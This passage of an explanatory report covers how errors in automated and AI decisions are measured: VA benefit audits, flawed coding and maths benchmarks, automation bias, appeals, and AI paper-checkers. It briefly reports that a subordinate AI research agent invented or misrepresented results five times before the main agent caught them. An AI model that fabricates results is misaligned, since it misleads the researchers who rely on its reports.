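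The sample covered only claims that the system had granted, so it gives no information about claims that the system passed to staff, who then wrongly refused them. The VA Office of Inspector General's earlier review of burial benefits shows why a sample should include refusals. That system could refuse claims, and one of its most common errors was to deny transportation costs when it should have sent the claim to a person. The inspectors estimated that it had wrongly processed 79 percent of transportation claims, compared with 10 percent of burial allowances and 5 percent of plot allowances.

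The inspectors also checked 20 newer decisions on survivors' benefits, from September and October 2025, and found similar errors. Twenty cases are enough to detect a fault that affects almost every decision, but too few to show whether payments had improved. If 5 percent of payments were still wrong, a random sample of 20 would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no wrong payments.

### The department's objections

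In its formal response, the department wrote that the inspectors had not made clear how they determined that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error, or how the two groups compared. The inspectors replied that they had reached no such conclusion. They said the early tests had only led them to sample that group more heavily, and the weights corrected for this in the totals. They also said they had explained the method to the department's chief of quality sampling at the start, and nobody had objected during the review. The department's quality staff, they added, agreed with the errors they had identified.

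This answers the objection as far as the totals are concerned. However, the department's request for a comparison was reasonable, and the review does not include one. The published figures are enough to work it out. Each sampled case involving high blood pressure represents about 12 decisions, and each of the others about 89.5. The only way to divide nine wrong payments between the groups and arrive at 418 is

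5 × 12 + 4 × 89.5 = 418

The inspectors must therefore have found wrong payments in five of the 80 cases involving high blood pressure and four of the other 80. Chance could easily explain a difference of one case.

The equal split made the overall estimate less precise, which would have been a stronger criticism. If the inspectors had divided the 160 cases in proportion to group size, the margin of error for wrong payments would have been roughly 230 decisions instead of 294.

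The department also maintains that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements. It argues that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. Its pension staff had earlier agreed with the inspectors that the notices were inadequate. This dispute affects the higher error rate but not the payments. Nearly all the decisions also lacked a detailed explanation that the department's manual then required. The department removed this requirement during the review, after the inspectors pointed out the omission in March 2025.

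The response also dates the first automated decisions of this kind to November 2019 rather than May 2020. That would mean the evidence fault took more than five years to surface, not almost five.

The department had been running its own quality checks throughout. For automated claims, reviewers used a checklist to determine whether the software had extracted the wrong data, broken its own rules or reached the wrong result. Unlike the checklist for claims decided by staff, it did not require them to check whether the decision summarized the evidence completely, so they could approve many decisions with the same omission.

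The department says it uses a separate checklist because the staff checklist is designed to catch variation between people, which software does not have. This is a good reason to check fewer automated letters, but not to check less of each one, because when software writes every letter the same way, a full review of one will probably reveal what is missing from all of them. The department agreed to revise the checklist, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed that recommendation on 8 July 2026. The recommendation to make the decisions themselves comply with the law and the manual was still open.

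### Benchmarks audited where models fail

An audit of cases not chosen at random can still prove something, but less than a random audit can. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs from open-source projects. An AI model gets the code and a description of the fault, and hidden tests determine whether its repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

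The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent) were seriously flawed. In 49 of them, the tests required a detail that a correct repair did not need. One problem could be solved only by a program with a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. Another 26 had tests for features missing from the description, and seven had other flaws.

OpenAI chose problems for the audit that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 percent, are flawed. It left 362 problems unexamined. If all of those are flawed too, the total is 444, or 88.8 percent. Choi and colleagues give a general formula for such limits. These limits allow for any result in the unchecked cases, whereas a confidence interval allows for chance in a random sample.

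The true share is probably much closer to the lower limit for the kind of flaw OpenAI was looking for. Tests that reject correct repairs make models fail, so most problems with such tests should be among the 138. Tests that accept wrong repairs make a problem look easy, so this audit would have missed most of them. OpenAI had chosen the 500 problems in 2024 from a set of 1,699 after three experts had reviewed each one, and that review had missed flaws too.

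OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the answers in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

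That estimate assumes that nearly all of the 445 tasks the filter passed are sound. Engineers could have tested this by checking a small random sample. If they had found no faults in 60 tasks, then by the rule of three they could have been 95 percent confident that at most about 5 percent of the 445, or 22 tasks, were broken.

The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the AI analysis, which reduces automation bias. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had selected, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them. Adding some unselected tasks would have shown whether the engineers were too quick to judge tasks broken.

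Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or 587, but by the engineers' count only 482 were not broken, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Overly lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and models may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training.

The research organization Epoch AI reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and human reviewers then began checking them. By June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. This means that 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent, contained an error. This figure may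 be higher than the first because the first left out less serious errors. It doesn't depend on extrapolating from a sample, but any errors the reviewers missed would raise it.

### Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

Auditors may be tempted to keep sampling until they get the answer they want. Suppose the example agency checks 50 claims, finds an error, dismisses it as bad luck and draws another 50. With a 2 percent error rate, a sample of 50 contains no errors with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. The chance that at least one of five such samples contains no errors is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89 percent. If the agency reports only that sample, it will understate its error rate.

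Auditors can legitimately stop early if they fix a suitable rule in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests audits that use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to remain valid however often the auditors look at the results. In the experiments, a program recalculated the interval after every record, for up to 5,000 records. The intervals must be wider than ordinary ones to allow for the extra looks.

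Election officials use the same idea in risk-limiting audits. They compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the results from the voting machines until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine result. The risk limit is the largest chance that, if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit will stop before a full count.

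Lindeman and Stark give an example with 10,000 ballots, in which the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The lead of 500 votes is 5 percent of all ballots, a figure called the diluted margin. If the auditors find no discrepancies, a risk limit of 10 percent requires

4.8 ÷ 0.05 = 96 ballots

The earlier sample-size formula helps explain this number. The machine does the most damage when it gives the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up, because this changes the lead by two votes. Wiping out a lead of 500 therefore takes at least 250 errors, or 2.5 percent of the ballots. The sample needed for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such error is ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.975 = 90.9, or 91 ballots. Lindeman and Stark's rule requires slightly more because it also has to work when the sample contains discrepancies. If the machine's reading of one sampled ballot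 overstated the lead by one vote, the auditors need 124 ballots, or 236 if it overstated the lead by two.

The number of ballots to check depends mainly on the winner's lead. With a diluted margin of 0.5 percent, the audit would need 960 ballots even if it found no discrepancies. A large election with a clear winner can require far fewer. Barack Obama received 61.1 percent of the 13.7 million ballots in California's 2008 presidential vote, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that a simpler type of risk-limiting audit would have needed to check only about 97 of them.

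All this depends on paper ballots that voters could check for themselves and that nobody has since altered. Paperless machines leave no independent record to compare with the result.

A benefits office could adapt the stopping rule. For example, it could keep checking sampled claims until it had strong evidence that fewer than 1 percent of decisions were wrong, and review every claim if that evidence did not appear. But a few miscounted ballots do not matter in an election if the same candidate still wins, whereas each wrong benefits decision affects a claimant. Even if an audit confirms a low error rate, the agency still has to find and correct the wrong decisions.

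## Reviewers, complaints and appeals as sources of detection

Auditors can check a few hundred decisions. Other people see many more for other reasons, such as a clerk who approves the software's recommendation, a claimant who opens a refusal letter, or a researcher who reads a paper. These people can report errors between audits, but only if they can recognise them and have a reason to do so.

### What a reviewer needs

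Suppose the example agency has a clerk approve every decision before the letter goes out. If the clerk sees only a calculated income of $1,500 and a limit of $1,200, the refusal looks right. The tax refund appears only in the bank statement, so the clerk needs to see the statement to catch the error.

The clerk also needs time to read it. Four clerks who each work 160 hours a month have less than four minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. Spending 15 minutes on each claim would take almost 16 clerks.

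A clerk who finds the refund must then be allowed to overrule the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that doing so should not hurt the clerk's career. If managers rate clerks by the number of claims they finish, stopping to disagree lowers a clerk's rating even when it helps the claimant. Clerks also need to hear how their earlier decisions turned out, or they may repeat the same mistake for years.

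Official descriptions of human review often leave out the conditions reviewers work under. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to benefits caseworkers. A public register stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show whether caseworkers were short of time, or had to write a justification for quality staff whenever they disagreed with Avola. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing is easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree, having them form their own view before they see the recommendation, and auditing a sample of agreements.

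### How often people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest measured effects of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
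|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This gap probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it may reflect the help that the radiologists got from correct ones. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold. A tenfold increase in odds would raise a 50 percent chance of an accurate decision to 91 percent.

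Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

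*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to move their estimate across a 25 percent threshold 67 times, correcting a wrong judgment 29 times and abandoning a right one 38 times. By this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at 7 percent, or 38 out of 560, but that total includes assessments in which the advice was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7 percent of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it seems to have made them larger.

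Reviewers may leave errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

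### When review helps

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. The two groups followed wrong advice at rates of 4 and 9 percent, and both ignored right advice significantly more often. *Man and machine* (2026) finds that judges frequently override algorithmic recommendations. One of the studies it covers found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

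Whether review reduces errors overall therefore depends on both kinds of mistake. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of these that reviewers correct, and d the share of right outputs that they spoil. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Suppose the example agency's reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturn 1 percent of the right ones. The error rate after review is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, or 1.98 percent, barely below the original 2 percent. Review is more useful when the software is wrong more often. If the software were wrong 20 percent of the time, the same reviewers would cut the error rate to 10.8 percent.

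*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial, found that general cardiologists' assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had help from AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported that 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant false statements, and they identified most of the model's false statements. This may have been easier than checking a stranger's benefit claim, because they were specialists with the patient's data in front of them and often described the false statements as mild.

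It is hard to say how well these rates apply to an office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. In the mammography experiment, almost a third of the suggestions after the trust-building phase were wrong, compared with 2 percent at the example agency. A clerk who has seen hundreds of right answers in a row may check less carefully than the radiologists did, although real consequences could make people more careful.

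### The blood-pressure claims

In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began a project that used software to list blood pressure readings and medications from veterans' medical records on a summary sheet. Staff used the sheet, along with the rest of the file, to decide whether to raise a veteran's disability rating. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the project's first 183 claims and found that staff had decided 16 (27 percent) wrongly. Given the sample size, the true share was probably between 17 and 36 percent.

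Of the 60 summary sheets, 28 had missing, incorrect or duplicate evidence. One listed a reading from 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and gave oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another showed only two of a veteran's three readings from the same day. One of the two was high enough for a larger payment, and the staff member granted it, apparently without looking up the third, which was too low. This looks like automation bias, since every sheet carried a note that staff had to check other sources.

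However, the inspectors attributed the wrong decisions mainly to instructions from the office in charge of the project. Staff had been told by email that one reading could be enough if it fitted the other evidence, but the department's manual required three for a disability examination. Staff told the inspectors that they would have decided an ordinary claim differently. The department later reviewed 35 claims decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correction. Fox News reported that incomplete data from the system had led to several wrong decisions, but did not mention the instructions.

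Whether some of the 16 errors count as errors depends on which standard is right. The department's lawyers advised that the law did not prohibit relying on one reading, but according to a later medical opinion, one reading was not enough. The department agreed with the inspectors' findings and settled on three readings.

The staff had the evidence and the authority to decide, but they were following the wrong standard. Their reviewers also missed errors. An internal review of 167 summary sheets reported 100 percent accuracy, even though inspectors had found some of those sheets deficient. An outside contractor then found errors in all 37 sheets it examined. Managers had known of problems with the sheets since January 2022, yet they did not question the perfect score. Quality reviewers had checked only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. With an error rate of 27 percent, a random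 sample of three would contain no errors 39 percent of the time (0.73³).

The department replied that the claims came from a prototype stage and that it had since improved the system, Fox News reported. The recommendation to fix the summary sheets remained open until 17 December 2025, according to a later VA OIG page.

The inspectors did not examine similar claims processed without the software, so the 27 percent error rate does not show whether automation made decisions worse. Staff can have higher error rates on other claims. 13News Now's *Millions of disability compensation claims for veterans were processed in 2023* reports an error rate as high as 76 percent for claims from veterans who said their disabilities kept them from working. Inspectors linked those errors to poor training.

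### When staff overrule the software

Overruling the software can also be a mistake. In the six months that VA OIG reviewed, an estimated 5,200 of the 50,800 overrides on veterans' claims (about 10 percent) were wrong.

| What staff overrode | Overrides | Sampled | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about an unnecessary reexamination | 664 | 137 | 482 |
| Warning about rating the same symptoms twice | 25,949 | 61 | 4,679 |
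| Warning about extra payments for housebound veterans | 11,371 | 10 | 0 |
| Calculated disability rating | 12,608 | 24 | 0 |
| Calculated start date | 162 | 12 | 0 |

Nine tenths of the estimated errors come from the second row, where the inspectors found 11 wrong overrides in a sample of 61. The 90 percent interval for the total therefore runs from about 3,000 to 7,300. The zeros are uncertain too. The inspectors found no errors in ten housebound overrides, but up to 26 percent of all housebound overrides, or almost 3,000, could still be wrong.

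Staff did worst on reexaminations, where about 73 percent of the overrides were wrong. The department's own analysis of such overrides was more favourable but found only 56 percent accurate. Some staff told the inspectors that, having received no feedback, they had believed their overrides were correct. The department plans to bring back individual feedback by the end of 2026.

The inspectors sampled only cases in which staff overruled the software, so these figures don't measure automation bias. Measuring how often staff wrongly accept the software's warnings and calculated results would also require sampling the ones they accepted.

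### What appeals can and cannot measure

An appeal corrects an error only if the person affected notices it, appeals and wins:

share corrected = share who notice × share of these who appeal × share of these who win

Suppose 20 percent of the people whom the example agency wrongly refuses realise that something is wrong, 10 percent of those appeal, and 75 percent of those win. The share corrected is

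0.20 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.015

or 1.5 percent. Of the 2,400 people wrongly refused in a year, 480 notice, 48 appeal and 36 win. The other 2,364 get nothing.

People may also give up because appeals take so long. The American Legion reports that Luttrell, a member of Congress, said many veterans were abandoning disability claims because of wrong decisions and slow appeals. Hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour, such as the larger payment based on two of three blood pressure readings.

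Now suppose the agency refuses 24,000 claims a year, and 12 of the people it rightly refused also appeal and lose. The agency then receives 60 appeals, of which 36 succeed, a success rate of 60 percent. The table compares this agency with a second one that makes five times as many errors but whose claimants are less likely to appeal.

| In one year | Example agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
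| Refusals | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,400 (10%) | 12,000 (50%) |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 48 | 48 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 12 | 12 |
| Successful appeals | 36 | 36 |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |

Nobody could distinguish the two agencies by their appeals. Similarly, if a health insurer loses most appeals against its refusals to pay for treatment, most of its refusals could still be right. If few patients appeal, the insurer could lose few appeals even when many of its refusals are wrong.

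Appeals are more useful as a warning that a rule is faulty. If the agency makes 200 wrong refusals a month and each has a 1.5 percent chance of being overturned on appeal, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one refusal from the first month will eventually be overturned (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰). By tracing that refusal through its log, the agency could find the rule that caused it and everyone else affected. In Michigan, judges and officials kept dismissing individual fraud accusations, but no one traced them back to their cause. By contrast, a rise in calls from Child Benefit claimants helped halt HMRC's enquiries within three months.

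### Did automation cause more errors on veterans' claims?

Recorded evidence-gathering errors on veterans' claims rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026, while the Department of Veterans Affairs expanded Automated Decision Support. In an investigation published by KSL, The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, linked the increase to that expansion. The department counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so the total depends on the number of appeals as well as on the quality of the work.

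The department's press secretary attributed the increase to appeals. He said the number of denials appealed through higher-level review, in which a more senior employee re-examines the claim, had quadrupled from 2020 to 2026. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so growth of that size could account for most of the increase. The years do not match exactly, and the growth since 2021 may have been smaller.

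But more appeals alone do not explain why reviewers sent back 35 percent of decisions in 2026, compared with 23 percent in 2021. The press secretary did not address this rise when The Beam asked. Automation could be the cause, but so could stricter reviewers, more complicated claims, or a change in who appeals. For example, more veterans may have hired lawyers who could pick out the strongest cases.

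The timing is also evidence that automation was not the only cause. The error count rose every year, including fiscal 2022, when the tool was just starting. By the end of that fiscal year, the blood-pressure project, which began in the same month as the tool, had completed only 183 claims of the type the inspectors reviewed.

The department's claim that there is "no evidence" against the tool goes too far. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records, after the department had denied an asthma claim without an examination. This case and the employees' complaints suggest that the tool can contribute to errors, but they do not show how often it does. John Niles, a lawyer who handles veterans' appeals, says there can be "no doubt" that the tool's growing use is a contributing cause, but the published figures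 do not support that certainty.

A senior official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94 percent and at its highest in two years. That figure comes from a sample that includes approved claims, so it avoids the main problem with appeals. But it measures accuracy for each medical condition, not for each claim. If a claim covers five conditions and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.94⁵, or about 73 percent. The figure also combines claims prepared with and without the tool, and its reliability depends on the reviewers, who in the blood-pressure project missed most of the problems.

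To settle the dispute, the department would have to draw random samples of claims for the same condition, some prepared with the tool and some without, and have reviewers search the full records without knowing which were which. It would then compare the share of claims in each group with at least one evidence-gathering error, whether or not the veteran appealed. If the rate without the tool were 10 percent, about 700 claims in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 15 percent. For each error, reviewers should also record whether the tool or a person missed the evidence.

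Older claims can help too, because the department introduced the tool in different offices and for different conditions at different times. If the tool causes errors, the rate should rise when an office starts using it or when it is extended to a new condition, compared with offices and conditions where it is not yet in use. The best test would be to randomly assign new claims to be processed with or without the tool. The department plans to use it on 90 percent of claims by the end of 2027, which would leave few claims for comparison.

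### Authors as reviewers of AI research

Research has no claimants who lose money and appeal, so detecting errors depends more on expert readers. Peer reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. To get better-informed reviewers, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to judge AI agents' work on questions the researchers had already spent months answering (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

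The researchers chose two unpublished NeurIPS submissions so that the agents could not look up the results. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 for AI use and additional computing power for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6.

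The persona paper got a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject). The authors found these faults, among others:

- The data were small, artificial or apparently hand-picked.
- One measure might have been circular.
- After a few signals inside the model had failed to work, the agent concluded that no such signal could work.
- The writing was so dense that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

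Spotting some of these faults requires knowledge of the subject. An ordinary reviewer with a few hours might accept a negative result that looks thorough, while someone who has worked on the question for months knows what else there was to try. AI reviewers had listed many of the same problems, but along with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The authors did credit the agents with good literature reviews, reasonable first ideas and a few interesting findings.

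The logs also showed five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft, but if it had missed one, the authors might not have been able to tell from the text.

The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Bias probably does not explain the whole result, because both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them before review.

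Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 78 percent of such questions, both papers would still be rejected about 5 percent of the time (0.22²). The two papers were also not a random sample of AI research. The study is better evidence of what agents can do and how they go wrong. The agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, so engineering was not the main obstacle. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced similar failures, so the failures are less likely to be due to one model or program.

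The authors did not grade any human work under the same conditions, so we don't know how a capable researcher new to the question would have done in six days. A fairer test would give the authors an agent's paper and a newcomer's paper without saying which was which. It would also show whether they can recognise good work that takes a different approach from their own.

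## Using AI models to look for errors

Expert reviewers are scarce, but an AI model can read a paper in minutes, so authors, conferences and public offices use models as checkers. A checker may read a paper for mistakes, compare a published method with its code, verify references, or screen decisions before they are issued, as some US states do with applications for food benefits. At the example agency, a checker could compare each bank statement with the facts in the database and flag the claims where they differ.

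### Known errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 onward. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and 32 had led to a retraction. Each model tested received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location.

OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1 percent of the errors. Only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported matched a known one, or about 15 false alarms for each correct report. The false alarms would include any genuine errors that nobody had acknowledged, though Son and colleagues consider such cases highly unlikely.

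Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) did much better in 2026 on part of the same benchmark. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One agent divides a paper into segments and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Other agents examine each segment with the full paper as context, and a final agent combines their reports and uses web searches to remove invented claims.

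| Checker | Errors to find | Share found | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | 91 of all kinds | 21.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt, 2026 | 29 in equations and proofs | 55.2% | Not counted |
| PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 29 in equations and proofs | 89.7% | Not counted |

The table makes the progress since 2025 look larger than it was. Jayaram and colleagues tested only mathematics and computer science papers, and left out duplicated images and the other errors that were hardest for o3 to detect. o3 had already found 62.6 percent of errors in equations and proofs at least once in four attempts. The 2026 test also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original required the right location too. One of PAT's developers checked every grade. Some of the retraction notices may also have been in the newer models' training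 data.

PAT found 26 of the 29 errors, so its true detection rate on errors like these could be from about 73 to 98 percent. Without a count of false alarms, it is hard to know how much work an author would have to do to find the real error in a report.

Google offered PAT to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Among those who answered a survey, 12 percent at STOC and 35 percent at ICML said PAT had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. But only 56 percent at STOC and 65 percent at ICML considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual, and authors often complained that it had wrongly called a proof incorrect. The 857 responses cover at most 18 percent of the submissions, and authors whom PAT had helped may have been more willing to answer.

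Other researchers insert errors into papers so that they know what a checker should find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, a speed-up was changed from 2.25 to 2.5 in the abstract but not in the results. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test of 12 systems on 357 inserted errors, which also used clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, so a single figure for "AI checkers" in general means little.

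In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system mentioned only 27 percent of inserted errors in its reviews. It used a small model, so this is not the limit of what AI can do. Some of the errors missing from its reviews appeared in the system's log, where a reader with access could have found them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a journal runs a checker on 1,000 papers, 50 of which contain a serious error. The checker finds 60 percent of these errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound papers:

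true alarms = 50 × 0.60 = 30

false alarms = 950 × 0.10 = 95

Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24 percent, are right. The result depends heavily on how common errors are.

| Papers with a serious error | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 6 | 99 | 6% | 4 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 |
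| 500 of 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 200 |

Reducing false alarms often raises the share of alarms that are right more than finding more errors does. If the checker in the second row found all 50 errors, 34 percent of its alarms would be right. If it still found 30 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound papers instead of 10 percent, 76 percent of its alarms would be right.

At the example agency, where 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the original checker would raise 120 true alarms and 980 false ones a month. At 15 minutes each, a clerk would need 275 hours to review them. If staff ran the checker only on the 250 claims with a one-off payment, 200 of which are wrong, it would raise the same 120 true alarms but only five false ones. A checker is therefore much more useful when staff already have some idea where the errors are.

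A paper that passes the check may still contain a serious error. Of the 875 papers the checker does not flag, 20 do, so passing lowers the chance of a serious error from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent.

Some models report errors in almost every article they check. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) examined articles from eight journals and found that Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in nearly all of them. GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90 percent of articles in six of the journals. A manual check of some of these reports found that several were wrong and others identified real but minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. An editor who investigated every flagged article would save little work by using such a model.

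### Why a second model may add little

If each of two checkers misses 40 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

or 16 percent. If they miss exactly the same errors, both still miss 40 percent and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 28 percent.

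The journal also has to decide what to do when the checkers disagree. The table assumes that both misses and false alarms are independent.

| Papers the journal investigates | Errors found, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by one checker | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Those flagged by either of two | 42 | About 181 | 19% |
| Those flagged by both | 18 | About 10 | 65% |

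If the two checkers always agreed, all three rows would be the same as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

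A majority vote among models corrects fewer errors when the models tend to make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

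Models may sometimes appear to make the same error because a test's answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) counted 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. If the official answers to some of these questions were incorrect, the models may have been right.

These figures also do not give ρ for two checkers, because they measure whether models make the same mistake when both are wrong, and a journal needs to know how often both miss the same error. SPOT has some evidence on this for repeated use of one model. On average, o3 found 18.4 percent of errors in one attempt and 37.8 percent in at least one of four. Four independent attempts would have found about 56 percent (1 − 0.816⁴). Repeating the check helped, but the model kept missing some of the same errors.

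Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors only a little. In the larger data set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that differences in how models were made help predict how often they fail together, so a journal could at least avoid pairing the most similar models.

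Adding a person may help more than adding another model. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models tended to list the same limitations of cancer studies, while experts listed different ones. GPT-5 found three errors that the human evaluator had missed, and the evaluator found two wrong Venn diagrams and a mislabelled table category that every model had missed.

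A journal can still benefit from using several models if people check what the models flag. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a person who checks a possible error that only one model flagged may find that the model is right. This approach also produces more false alarms.

### Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

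Some checks do not depend on a model's judgement for their verdict, although a model may help to set them up. The simplest is to look up references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a program that extracts the title, authors and venue from each reference and searches for a matching publication. If it finds no similar title or authors, a person searches by hand, because a typing error or an obscure source can make a real work look invented.

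A program could check whether the works cited in the Australian age-verification report exist. It should search a catalogue of publications rather than rely on AI search summaries. This check cannot show whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for.

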